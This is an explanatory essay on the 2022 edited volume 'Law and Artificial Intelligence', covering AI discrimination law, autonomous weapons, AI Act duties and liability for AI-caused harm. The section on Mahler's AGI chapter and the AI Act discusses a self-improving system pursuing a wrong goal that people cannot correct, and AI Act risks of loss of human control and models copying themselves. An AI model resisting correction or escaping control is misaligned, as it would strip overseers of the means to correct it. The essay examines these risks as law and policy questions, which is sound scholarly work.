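# "Law and Artificial Intelligence" (2022), edited by Bart Custers and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga

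## What is the book, who wrote it and how was it received?

*Law and Artificial Intelligence: Regulating AI and Applying AI in Legal Practice* (2022) is an academic volume of 27 chapters on how the law should govern artificial intelligence (AI) and how lawyers, courts, police and lawmakers use AI in their own work. AI is the field that builds computer systems for tasks people usually need intelligence to do. Bart Custers and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, both of Leiden University in the Netherlands, edited the book. T.M.C. Asser Press in The Hague published it as number 35 in its Information Technology and Law Series.

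The hardback came out on 6 July 2022 and the paperback on 7 July 2023. According to the publisher's catalogue, the book has xii + 569 pages and is intended for people without a background in technology, especially those who may encounter AI at work, such as judges, lawyers, prosecutors, police officers and policy advisers. Custers and Fosch-Villaronga signed their acknowledgements in May 2022, thirteen months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The contributors therefore wrote while the Act was still a draft and before most of the public had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

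### The editors and the Leiden programme

Custers has a background in both law and physics. When the book appeared, he was professor of Law and Data Science at Leiden and director of eLaw, the law school's centre for law and digital technologies. From 2009 to 2013 he advised successive Dutch ministers of justice, and until 2016 he headed the department for crime and law enforcement at the justice ministry's research centre. His earlier books cover drones, laundering cybercrime profits through bitcoin, and profiling, which means inferring people's characteristics, preferences or likely behaviour from data.

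Fosch-Villaronga, then an assistant professor at eLaw, works on robots, especially in healthcare. He is a qualified lawyer in Spain, wrote *Robots, Healthcare, and the Law*, and in 2020 sat on a European Commission sub-group that worked on revising the EU's general product safety rules. He also co-led a project on AI systems that classify people by gender.

Both editors wrote about these interests in the volume. Custers wrote chapter 11, on criminal law. Fosch-Villaronga co-wrote chapter 6, on diversity and inclusion, and chapter 18, on AI in company boardrooms. Including their joint introduction, the editors wrote or co-wrote four of the 27 chapters, and no one else contributed to more than one.

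Custers and Fosch-Villaronga (2022) announced the book that August and explained that the idea came out of SAILS, the Society, Artificial Intelligence and Life Sciences programme at Leiden University. The university's *About SAILS* describes it as one of nine interdisciplinary programmes there, open to any Leiden researcher who works on AI and supported by seven new professorial chairs. Its members work in very different fields. Archaeologists use AI to spot Roman villas from the air, and medical researchers use it to recognise diseased tissue. One of the programme's stated questions is the legal one of which decisions AI can make and who will be responsible for them. Custers coordinated the law faculty's share of SAILS, and scholars affiliated with the programme wrote many of the chapters.

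Most of the work took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hadassah Drukarch, then a research assistant at eLaw, kept the authors to their deadlines and co-wrote chapter 18. Several of the book's own authors reviewed chapters, as did ten outside scholars thanked in the acknowledgements, which do not specify who read what. The editor-in-chief of the series, Simone van der Hof, also belonged to eLaw. These arrangements are not unusual for an edited volume, where contributors often review one another, but they made the review friendlier than anonymous review at a journal. The phrase "peer-reviewed" therefore carries somewhat less weight here than it would for a journal article.

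### Five parts and an uneven split

The editors grouped most of the chapters into public law and private law. Public law governs the state and its dealings with people, and includes constitutional, human rights, criminal and tax law. Private law governs dealings among people and companies, and its core is contract and liability for harm. Each page count below runs from the start of a part's first chapter to the start of the next part's first chapter.

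| Part | Chapters | Number of chapters | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Introduction | 1–3 | 3 | 70 |
| II. Public Law | 4–12 | 9 | 166 |
| III. Private Law | 13–20 | 8 | 174 |
| IV. Legal Practice | 21–23 | 3 | 64 |
| V. The Future of AI | 24–27 | 4 | 84 |

This arrangement comes from the publisher's front matter, which is the safer guide. One Australian bookseller's listing omits the heading of Part V, so the last four chapters seem to belong to the part on legal practice, making it look more than twice its real size.

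The book doesn't separate public and private law as strictly as its headings suggest. Custers and Fosch-Villaronga put competition law under private law, which is debatable, since public authorities such as the European Commission do much of the enforcement. The private law part also includes a chapter on the constitutional rights of elderly patients, because its subject is automated care. A chapter on the employment of disabled people is under public law because its author approaches the topic through human rights. Readers looking for all the material on healthcare or work need to check both parts.

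The book covers the two halves of its subtitle unevenly. Regulation gets 17 chapters and about 340 pages in Parts II and III. The part on legal practice has three chapters and 64 pages, roughly a ninth of the book. Only one of those chapters, Stuart Weinstein's study of lawyers' perceptions of AI, is about practising lawyers. Annemarie Drahmann and Anne Meuwese write about lawmaking, and Antonella Zarra uses machine learning to analyse what legal scholars have published on AI.

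The headings slightly understate the second theme. Custers's chapter on criminal law and Aleksandra Bal's on the use of opaque statistical models against VAT fraud are in the public law part, but both treat AI largely as a tool for officials. Moving them to the second theme gives it 5 chapters against 15 on regulation, and those 5 still take up fewer than a hundred pages. The book is mainly about regulating AI, with a shorter study of legal practice.

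Thirty-seven people wrote the book. Sixteen chapters have a single author and eleven have two or three. The editors described the contributors as coming from different countries and academic backgrounds, but the front matter gives an institution only for the two editors and Drukarch, which is not enough to count contributors by university or country. The chapter titles give a rough idea of the law the book covers. The only legal systems they name are those of the Netherlands and the European Union, apart from one reference to international humanitarian law. No title mentions privacy or data protection, which is striking because European law has regulated automated decisions longest in that field and Custers has published widely on it. Chapters on other subjects may well discuss it.

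### The three introductory chapters

Custers and Fosch-Villaronga open the volume with "Humanizing Machines", a 26-page introduction and overview. Roy de Kleijn follows with a 14-page history that compares artificial and biological intelligence. Andreas Häuselmann provides the technical background in chapter 3, *Disciplines of AI* (2022), which compares definitions of AI and then describes five branches of the field: machine learning, automated reasoning, computer vision, affective computing (the detection of emotion by computer) and natural language processing.

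Häuselmann's doctoral thesis, *EU privacy and data protection law applied to AI* (2024), contains another version of the same text. It starts from the lack of an agreed official definition of AI. Older definitions rely on terms as unclear as the one they are meant to explain. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1968 of making machines do things that would require intelligence in humans, which leaves "intelligence" undefined. Alan Turing's test of 1950 uses behaviour instead of a definition. An interrogator questions a hidden human and a hidden machine, and the machine counts as intelligent if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which.

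Häuselmann defines AI as machines that carry out tasks requiring capabilities usually associated with humans, and that do so autonomously, making their own decisions on the designer's behalf, and adaptively, learning from their environment. The definition matters to lawyers because a statute on AI applies only to what it defines as AI. Adaptiveness is a demanding requirement. Häuselmann gives Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of AI, but it won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions and scoring them by criteria its engineers had largely built in. It did little that could be called learning from its environment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, defines AI more cautiously, stating that systems vary in how much they adapt after deployment. A legislator who required adaptiveness would therefore exclude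 systems that the OECD's wording includes, although Häuselmann regards the two definitions as well aligned.

The thesis uses Deep Blue as an example of narrow AI, which is built for one task. General AI, which the book returns to in chapter 26, would perform at a human level across all tasks. Häuselmann classes all current systems as narrow, including ChatGPT. The support for this is thin, since it rests partly on a textbook from 2011, years before the first large language models. A program that drafts contracts, translates and writes code doesn't fit well under a definition based on a single task, whether or not it counts as general AI.

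Much of Häuselmann's account is about machine learning, which most of the legal problems in the book depend on. Machine learning software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. In supervised learning, it learns to map an input *x* to an output *y* from examples that include the correct output. Häuselmann's example is a set of correctly labelled pictures of lions, horses and cows. The software adjusts its internal parameters until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. A person then tests it on new pictures, because success on ones it has already seen would prove little. This is classification, because the output is a category. Regression predicts a number, such as the likely age of someone watching a video.

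In unsupervised learning, the software looks for structure in data without labels. For instance, it might sort an online shop's customers into groups with similar buying habits, so that the shop can send each group different advertisements. Since there are no correct answers, it is hard to measure how well such a system performs. Häuselmann also describes combinations of the two approaches, which use a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in response to rewards.

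The difference between supervised learning and clustering matters in law. With supervised learning, a court can ask who supplied the labels and whether they were right. If the labels are past hiring decisions and those decisions were biased, the software will learn the bias. A clustering program uses no labels, so someone who objects to the group it put them in has no correct answer to appeal to.

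Chapter 3 does not include robotics among its five branches of AI, although the publisher's description of the book opens with killer robots and surgical robots, and several later chapters discuss such machines. In the thesis, Häuselmann excludes AI with a physical body because it raises different questions, such as liability. That limit is sensible for a thesis on privacy, but in a volume with a group of chapters on liability, it leaves readers without a technical introduction to some of the machines discussed.

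### Reception and comparable books

A search for journal reviews of the book found none. Leiden University, the book's home institution, announced it in *eLaw publishes a new book on Law and AI*. The legal research blog beSpacific listed it under recommended books, but the entry repeats the publisher's selling points word for word and adds no assessment. High Point University includes the book in a library guide, also with the publisher's description, and Texas A&M University has the electronic edition in its library catalogue. These entries show that some American librarians thought the book worth listing, but not what specialists thought of its arguments. Usage figures are also scarce. The repository of the Dutch Open University records 22 downloads of chapter 3, which excludes anyone who read it through Springer, the distributor. Price may have deterred readers, since Springer keeps the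 text behind a subscription and charges $79.99 for the electronic book and $99.99 for either printed edition.

The nearest comparable volume is De Bruyne and Vanleenhove's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2021), which has chapters on insurance, credit scoring, social security and Belgian contract law. Its second edition (2023) expanded from 18 chapters to 20. Nathalie Smuha's *Cambridge Handbook on the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which came out of a summer school in Leuven, shares the European focus. It has six chapters on AI, philosophy and ethics before those on law, includes a separate chapter on data protection, and is free to read online.

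## What does the book ask of public regulation, from discrimination to general AI?

Five of the nine chapters on public law deal with discrimination or equal treatment. Software that sorts people can disadvantage a group even if nobody intended it and the software has no record of who belongs to the group. Legislators wrote most anti-discrimination law with human managers and officials in mind, so an important question is how well it applies when software does the sorting.

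### Direct and indirect discrimination

In EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule or practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Directive 2006/54 defines both for sex discrimination at work.

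In an invented example, a company receives applications from 100 men and 100 women and uses a software tool to choose whom to interview. The tool does not use sex as an input, but it selects 60 of the men and 30 of the women.

A rejected woman would struggle to prove direct discrimination, because she would have to show that she was rejected because of her sex, and the tool never had data on her sex. She might still succeed if the tool marked her down for something inseparable from sex. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct discrimination. A criterion that only correlates with sex, such as a gap in employment, would not normally be enough.

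Indirect discrimination suits her case better. She must identify the practice, here the use of the tool, and show that it puts women at a particular disadvantage. If the tool were equally likely to select men and women, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in 20,000 times. If only ten men and ten women had applied and the tool had selected six men and three women, the rates would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap quite often and the figures would prove little. EU law sets no numerical threshold. American federal guidelines of 1978 used a four-fifths rule of thumb, which in this example would flag any selection rate for women below 48%, four-fifths of the men's 60%.

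Once she has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. It can dispute the comparison, for instance by showing that fewer of the women had a qualification the job requires. It can also try to justify the practice. If the tool marks down career gaps, which are more common among women, the employer might argue that people without gaps do the job better, but it would need evidence. Even then, the defence would fail if a workable alternative did less harm. The employer could hardly call the career-gap variable necessary if dropping it raised the number of women selected to 50 and the people hired performed just as well.

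In practice the claimant may never get this far, because she knows her own result but not the other 199. In *Meister* (2012) the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although a refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence. *Discriminatory AI and the Law* adds that an applicant who is not hired cannot prove that he would have been a good employee. The employer finds out about its bad hires but never about the good candidates the tool rejected, so its own performance data can make the tool look better than it is.

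### Five chapters on equal treatment

Dolores Morondo Taramundi addresses the general problem in chapter 4, on the inputs and limits of anti-discrimination law when machines make decisions. Scholars still disagree about how new the problem is. *Discrimination Revised* (Nardocci, 2026) describes the view that discrimination by AI is distinctive because the machine supplements the human decision-maker and sometimes takes the leading role. The hiring example supports a more modest position, that the legal definitions fit the tool reasonably well and the main difficulty is getting the evidence.

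In chapter 5, María López Belloso calls for a feminist and intersectional approach to gender bias. An intersectional approach looks at people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Suppose 20 of the men and 20 of the women in the example belong to an ethnic minority, and the tool selects applicants as follows.

| Selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic majority | 46 of 80 | 29 of 80 | 75 of 160 |
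| Ethnic minority | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 15 of 40 |
| All applicants | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 90 of 200 |

A comparison by ethnicity alone gives success rates of 47% and 38%, and chance could easily explain that difference in groups of this size. But the 20 minority women have a success rate of only 5%. A court that considers one characteristic at a time would see the disadvantage to women but miss how much worse it is for minority women. The Court of Justice took roughly that approach in *Parris* (2016), where it declined to recognise a combined ground of discrimination if neither ground was established separately. *Artificial intelligence, fundamental rights and intersectionality*, published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, finds that the EU's newer digital laws also neglect combined discrimination, although it credits the AI Act with the strongest anti-discrimination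 rules among them. Its claim that the Act bans AI systems that breach non-discrimination principles goes too far. The Act bans a short list of specific practices and treats recruitment software as high-risk, which means that companies may sell and use it if they meet certain duties.

In *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, Fosch-Villaronga and Poulsen (2022) examine how algorithms, their developers and their users can make AI systems biased. Gender classifiers, for example, usually sort everyone into male or female and use sex as the reference point, so they misclassify people whose gender differs from their sex. The chapter also cites a study of Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw that scores how toxic a text is. Perspective rated the tweets of several drag queens as more toxic than those of white supremacists because it did not account for the socially valuable way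 some LGBTQ+ people reclaim insults. Fosch-Villaronga and Poulsen leave open whether the training data contained too few LGBTQ+ voices or whether the people labelling it had marked the reclaimed words as derogatory. The difference matters because collecting more data would not correct bad labels.

The book quotes a definition from Google researchers under which a set of people is more diverse the more closely it matches a target distribution. This test differs from the legal one. If 100 men and 50 women applied and a selection tool chose 60% of each, women would make up only a third of those selected. That falls short of a target of one half, even though the tool treated the two groups alike.

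They propose more diverse design teams, more explicit policies and "gendering algorithms", which means taking sex and gender into account when building a system. The case for gendering algorithms is strong in medicine, where a system that ignores sex can be unsafe. In hiring, however, a company that gave its tool each applicant's sex to raise women's scores would risk direct discrimination against men. EU law permits positive action only within limits, and in *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. Using data on sex to audit the results carries much less legal risk than using it to choose candidates.

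Disabled applicants need a different kind of protection, because their needs vary so much that group averages may reveal little. If the invented tool scored recorded interviews partly on speech, it might reject the only deaf applicant, and comparing rates would not show it. *Artificial Intelligence in Disability Employment* (Alexiadou, 2022) approaches the subject through reasonable accommodation. The UN disability convention defines this as the changes a person needs in a particular case to enjoy their rights equally with others, as long as they do not impose a disproportionate or undue burden. Under the convention, denying such a change is discrimination. The deaf applicant could therefore ask for another form of interview without proving anything about deaf people in general. Alexiadou also treats AI as a possible means of accommodation, through devices and applications that extend what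 a worker can do, so an employer might have to switch off one AI tool for a candidate and buy another.

In chapter 10 Clarisse Laupman, Laurianne-Marie Schippers and Marilia Papaléo Gagliardi study automated immigration decisions in Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and a European pilot project. They conclude that such decisions can discriminate against migrants and have probably done so from the start. In the clearest case, the British Home Office used a program that graded visa applicants red, amber or green, with nationality as one of the factors. It dropped the program in 2020, after campaigners went to court but before a ruling. Unlike the invented hiring tool, this program used a sensitive characteristic directly. Immigration law makes that harder to challenge, since states routinely demand visas from some nationalities and not others, and the EU's directive on racial equality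 does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. Laupman and her colleagues recommend more openness about the variables used in training and regular testing for bias. The British case supports the call for openness, because campaigners could challenge the use of nationality only once they knew about it. It is weaker evidence of how often the program led to wrong decisions, since no court ruled on it.

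### Autonomous weapons and social media

In chapter 8, Valeria Chiappini Koscina asks who is criminally responsible when an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, commits what would be a grave breach of the laws of war. Such crimes require a guilty state of mind, and a machine has none that a court could punish. Suppose a commander activates a weapon to attack tanks and it kills people at a market. If the commander expected this, the case is fairly ordinary, but if the commander knew only of a small risk, the outcome depends on the legal standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for wilful attacks on civilians, while the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, is hard to apply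 here because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime. SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, considers the same problems and also asks whose conduct during a weapon's development could lead to criminal responsibility. The AI Act does not apply to military systems.

In *The Risks of Social Media Platforms for Democracy*, Longo (2022) makes the more contested argument that personalised information creates filter bubbles, which narrow the range of political ideas people meet, and that closed online spaces for the like-minded threaten democracy and liberty. He examines an approach to regulation based on the platforms' economics and how people pay for their services. The evidence for these harms is weaker than his argument requires. According to Columbia Global's *What Is Social Media Doing to Democracy?* (2025), no one can quantify what effect, if any, the platforms have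 on public discourse. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, is partly a response to this uncertainty. It requires the largest platforms to assess their risks to elections and civic debate and to open data to approved researchers, but largely doesn't regulate how people pay for the platforms.

### Mahler on artificial general intelligence

The last part of the book covers longer-range questions. In chapter 25, Sümeyye Elif Biber and Marianna Capasso consider brain-computer interfaces and personal assistants that support human thinking. They find that neither integrates fully with the user's mental processes, and they call for absolute protection of mental integrity together with mental privacy. Absolute protection means that a state may not override the right even for a good reason, as with the ban on torture. Hin-Yan Liu and Victoria Sobocki close the volume with five frames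 for future AI law and policy: influence, immersion, intensity, integration and interaction.

In *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, Mahler (2022) asks whether the EU's work on AI policy is relevant to AGI and what regulating AGI might involve. Like Häuselmann, he contrasts AGI with narrow AI. He describes AGI as a system that could have cognitive abilities similar to or beyond those of humans and perform a broad range of tasks. He defines it by what it can do and leaves aside whether a conscious machine would deserve rights.

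Mahler's main concern is AI that improves itself. The statistician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. This process might end in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Its speed would depend on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher on whom Mahler draws most, expresses the speed as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further progress. For example, if the first new version takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of versions will fit into two years, but if each takes twice as long, the tenth alone will take 512 years.

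A superintelligent system would be dangerous if it pursued the wrong goal and people could not correct it. Mahler cites Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. He also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure of the purpose they give a machine if they cannot interfere with it later. Law usually works after the event, through fines, damages or prosecution, which come too late if nobody can stop the system.

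The AI Act, as the Commission proposed it in April 2021, defined AI broadly enough to include AGI built by machine learning, but its main duties depended on particular uses, such as sorting job applications. Those duties would have applied to a general system only if someone intended it for a listed use. Mahler therefore reads the proposal as directly regulating only specific types of narrow AI. He does not treat this as an urgent defect, because researchers were unsure that AGI was feasible and he considers the worst superintelligence scenarios highly controversial and uncertain. He concludes that regulating existing narrow AI should be a priority.

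There is a good case for regulating narrow systems before general AI. People were already losing visas and jobs because of narrow systems, and a legislator could identify the victims, study the failures and write duties that an inspector can check. In 2021 there was no AGI to test a rule on. A 2016 White House report, which Mahler cites repeatedly, recommended tackling the risks already visible as the best preparation for more speculative ones. Regulators who learn to audit a hiring tool also gain staff and methods they can use later.

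The case against it depends on timing and the size of the possible loss. A small chance of an irreversible disaster can justify precautions that a small chance of an ordinary accident would not. Mahler cites David Collingridge, whose dilemma supports both sides. Early on, regulators know too little about a technology to control it well, and by the time they know enough, it is hard to change. Legislation is also slow. More than four years passed between the Commission's proposal and the first duties on general-purpose models. Mahler could reply that four years hardly matter, given a survey published in 2018 in which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years. But when the same research group repeated the survey in 2023, the estimated date was earlier, at 2047.

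### What the EU did instead

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, began work on general-purpose AI in late 2021. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators in 2023 and made the subject one of the most controversial in the negotiations. They reached a compromise that December after a final session of 36 hours. The adopted Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Gstrein and colleagues point out that such a model does not fit easily into risk categories that depend on purpose, so the legislators gave it separate rules.

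All providers of these models have transparency duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its preamble lists risks to consider, including loss of human control and models that copy themselves or train other models. These risks are part of the scenario in Mahler's chapter, although the Act never mentions AGI.

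These rules took effect in almost the reverse of the order Mahler recommended. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, came first, in February 2025, followed by duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. High-risk systems, including hiring tools, were due to come under the Act in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so employers cannot rely on the original date. The woman in the invented example has had to manage with the older equality directives, while the makers of the most capable models already had new obligations.

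Progress in AI has made this order easier to defend. Mahler wrote when GPT-3 was the leading language model, and he quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the technologist Massimo Chiriatti, who compared it to a search engine that answers without understanding. By late 2026 a single model could write software, prove new theorems and draft legal arguments, and AI companies were using their models to help develop the next ones. People can still disagree about whether this amounts to AGI, but legislators can no longer reasonably treat broadly capable AI as a distant possibility that can wait until narrow AI is under control.

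The Act nevertheless has a gap where it matters most for self-improvement. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A company that kept its best model in-house and used it only to build a successor could argue that the duties did not yet apply, but this is how a feedback loop of the kind Good described would begin.

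Enforcement is also new. Under the adopted text, the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The dispute over priorities has also reached the office that applies the rules. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March, in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office had links to effective altruism, a movement that in his account stresses humanity's long-term wellbeing. He described their focus on catastrophe as gaining ground over a tradition centred on human rights. His article is a comment piece, and officials' connections are weak evidence of how they will decide a case. But staff time is limited, and the more of it the office uses to test models for loss of control, the less it has to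 examine how they stereotype people.

In a later chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, the volume by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025), Mahler argues that the Act does rely on risk but follows no single method. He finds a patchwork of legislative strategies that treat risk in different and sometimes inconsistent ways. The rules described above support his argument. A hiring tool counts as high-risk because of what an employer uses it for, while a general-purpose model can, even before anyone uses it, come under the strictest duties because of the computing power used to train it.

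## Who should pay when AI causes harm, and who owns what it makes?

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation. People must seek compensation through private law, which offers four main routes. Contractual liability makes people pay for losses they cause by failing to do what they promised. Fault-based liability makes people pay for harm they cause carelessly or deliberately, even to strangers. Strict liability makes people pay for harm caused by a particular source of danger, such as an animal or a car, even if they were not careless. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, also without proof of carelessness.

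### De Conca's liability gap

AI can cause harm that fits none of these routes well. In *Bridging the liability gaps*, De Conca (2022) calls it a "liability gap" when applying existing rules to harm caused by AI gives an unsatisfying result, particularly for the injured party. Her chapter concerns systems that learn and that pursue an objective with considerable autonomy. Both features weaken the link between a person's conduct and the harm. A developer may be unable to foresee a mistake caused by a rule the software learned, and the user did not make the decision. Many systems are also opaque, so even an expert may struggle to explain a particular answer. With a developer, data supplier, seller and user all involved, the victim may not know whom to sue.

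In one of De Conca's invented scenarios, a bank discriminates against a customer called Alice. Thescenario resembles the alleged discrimination against women in a 2019 investigation of Apple's credit card. De Conca notes that Alice may have a contract with the bank or still be negotiating one, but the bank is not automatically liable under contract law, because her loss comes from discrimination, which is illegal with or without a contract. If her loss is purely financial, her chances of compensation also depend on where she lives, since European countries differ widely on when people can recover such losses.

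The chapter covers contract law, extra-contractual law (liability that does not depend on a contract), product liability, mandatory insurance, company law and legal personhood for AI. De Conca finds challenges with each and argues that the guiding principle must be to protect individuals, particularly their dignity, rights and interests.

This principle gives clearer reasons to reject some remedies than to choose among the others. If an AI system were a legal person, a victim could sue it, but it would have only the money someone gave it, so its owners could use personhood to limit what they pay. They could do the same by placing the system in a company with few assets. Mandatory insurance is better because it ensures that victims can be compensated even if the defendant can't pay, as it does after car accidents. But a liability insurer normally pays only if its customer is liable, so insurance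 doesn't settle who should be liable.

### A missed tumour

Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system that reads lung scans. In trials it found 95 of every 100 tumours, while radiologists found 90. The system finds no tumour on one patient's scan, and the radiologist agrees. Nine months later, another hospital finds a tumour that was visible on the first image.

Her contract claim is against the hospital. Hospitals usually promise careful treatment, not a correct diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis alone is not a breach. She would have to show that the hospital failed to take that care, for example by using a system unsuited to her type of scan. If a public health service treated her without a contract, as is normal in Britain, she has no contract claim.

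For a fault-based claim, she must show that someone was careless. The radiologist relied on a system with a better record than most colleagues, the hospital chose one that had done well in trials, and the developer had tested it thoroughly. All three may have acted reasonably. Even if one of them was careless, she must also prove that the delay harmed her. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a patient that a lump was harmless, and the delay reduced his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived even with prompt treatment. Some countries, including France, do compensate people for a lost chance.

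Strict liability would spare her from proving carelessness, but only if a law imposes it on this activity. Many countries have such laws for cars and animals, but few have them for diagnostic software. She would still have to prove that the missed diagnosis made her worse off.

That leaves product liability, which was governed by a 1985 EU directive when the book appeared. Lawyers disagreed about whether software sold on its own was a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a system to find every tumour. Hers may be one of the five in every hundred that it misses. She would have a better case if the system found only 70 of every 100 tumours in patients like her and the developer gave no warning, but the developer holds those figures. The developer could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the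 defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

AI causes only part of her difficulty. Mr Gregg lost because of a human doctor's mistake, and radiologists in this example miss twice as many tumours as the software. AI adds to the difficulty because she may find that no person was careless, and because the best evidence belongs to a company she has never dealt with.

### Contracts, operators and care

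In chapter 14, de Graaf and Wuisman ask how Dutch contract law would treat someone in the hospital's position. They adapted the chapter for a Dutch law journal as *Contractuele aansprakelijkheid voor het gebruik van AI-systemen* (de Graaf and Wuisman, 2021), which examines three defences a business could raise if its AI system harms a customer.

The first defence is that the system was state of the art, so there was no breach. In a 2020 case about an eye implant, the Dutch Supreme Court held that a hospital does not breach its contract merely because later research shows that a product it used was unsuitable. If courts extended this to AI, a newer version that detected the patient's tumour would not prove that the old one was inadequate. De Graaf and Wuisman point out that the defence has wider effects in contract law than in product liability, because without a breach the customer loses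 the right to demand performance or end the contract as well as the right to damages.

The second defence is that the business had no influence over what the system learned. It is weaker, because the Dutch Civil Code generally puts the risk of unsuitable equipment on whoever chose to use it, even if they were not at fault. De Graaf and Wuisman explain that the business usually knows more about the equipment than the customer does, can investigate it and can decide not to use it. The result may differ if the customer supplied the equipment or insisted on it.

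The third defence is that the rule on equipment does not cover software, because it applies only to "things", which the code defines as tangible objects. Under this rule, a hospital could therefore be liable for a faulty scalpel but not for faulty software. De Graaf and Wuisman argue that courts need not keep to the literal definition, and suggest asking whether the rule serves the same purpose for software as for physical tools. In 2012 the Supreme Court applied the law of sale to standard software, including downloads.

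In Chapter 15, *Digging into the Accountability Gap*, Prifti, Stamhuis and Heine (2022) examine a law proposed by the European Parliament and apply the proposal to healthcare. It would make "operators", those who control an AI system, liable for the harm it causes. They note that liability law had no existing model for this role. The Parliament's resolution of October 2020 distinguished a "frontend" operator, who has some control over the system and benefits from using it, from a "backend" operator, usually the developer or whoever maintains it. Both would be liable for the whole loss, strictly so for high-risk systems, up to a cap. Neither could escape liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

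This would help the patient, who could sue the hospital or the developer without working out which of them was at fault. But de Graaf and Wuisman noticed that the text did not require a breach or a defect, which they took to be a drafting mistake. Read literally, the text could make a hospital pay for every harmful miss by a system that outperforms its radiologists, which would give the hospital a reason to go back to using radiologists instead.

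In chapter 16, Bertolini and Arian write about automated care and the constitutional rights of patients in an ageing population. Compensation protects some of the interests involved poorly. For example, a care robot might give an elderly man the right medicine on time but leave him without human company for days. The robot is not defective and he has no injury a doctor could certify, but he may have a serious complaint about how the care home treats him.

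The three liability chapters agree that autonomy makes it hard to identify who should answer for harm, but they differ in how much new law they consider. De Conca surveys remedies across private law, de Graaf and Wuisman show what judges could do by reinterpreting a national code, and Prifti and his co-authors study a new category of defendant. The Dutch rule on equipment is the most useful existing law for the patient because she would not need to explain why the system failed. But it would not help her if the system was suitable by the standards of its day.

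### One directive withdrawn, another about to apply

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, two months after the book came out. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and created a rebuttable "presumption of causality". Courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault influenced the system's output, but the claimant would generally still have had to prove the fault and that the output caused the damage. The patient who cannot find anyone careless would have gained little. *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* (Noto La Diega and Bezerra, 2024) criticises the focus on fault for similar reasons and argues that the risks of AI could justify strict liability.

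In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It gave formal notice of the withdrawal on 6 October 2025.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that still controls its software can no longer avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after release if an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, caused it.

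The new rules on evidence would help the patient most. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the system's results for patients like her. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. But she still loses if the system worked as well as anyone was entitled to expect. The developer can also still argue that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may exclude this defence. A hospital that only uses the system is not a manufacturer, so national law still governs her claim against it.

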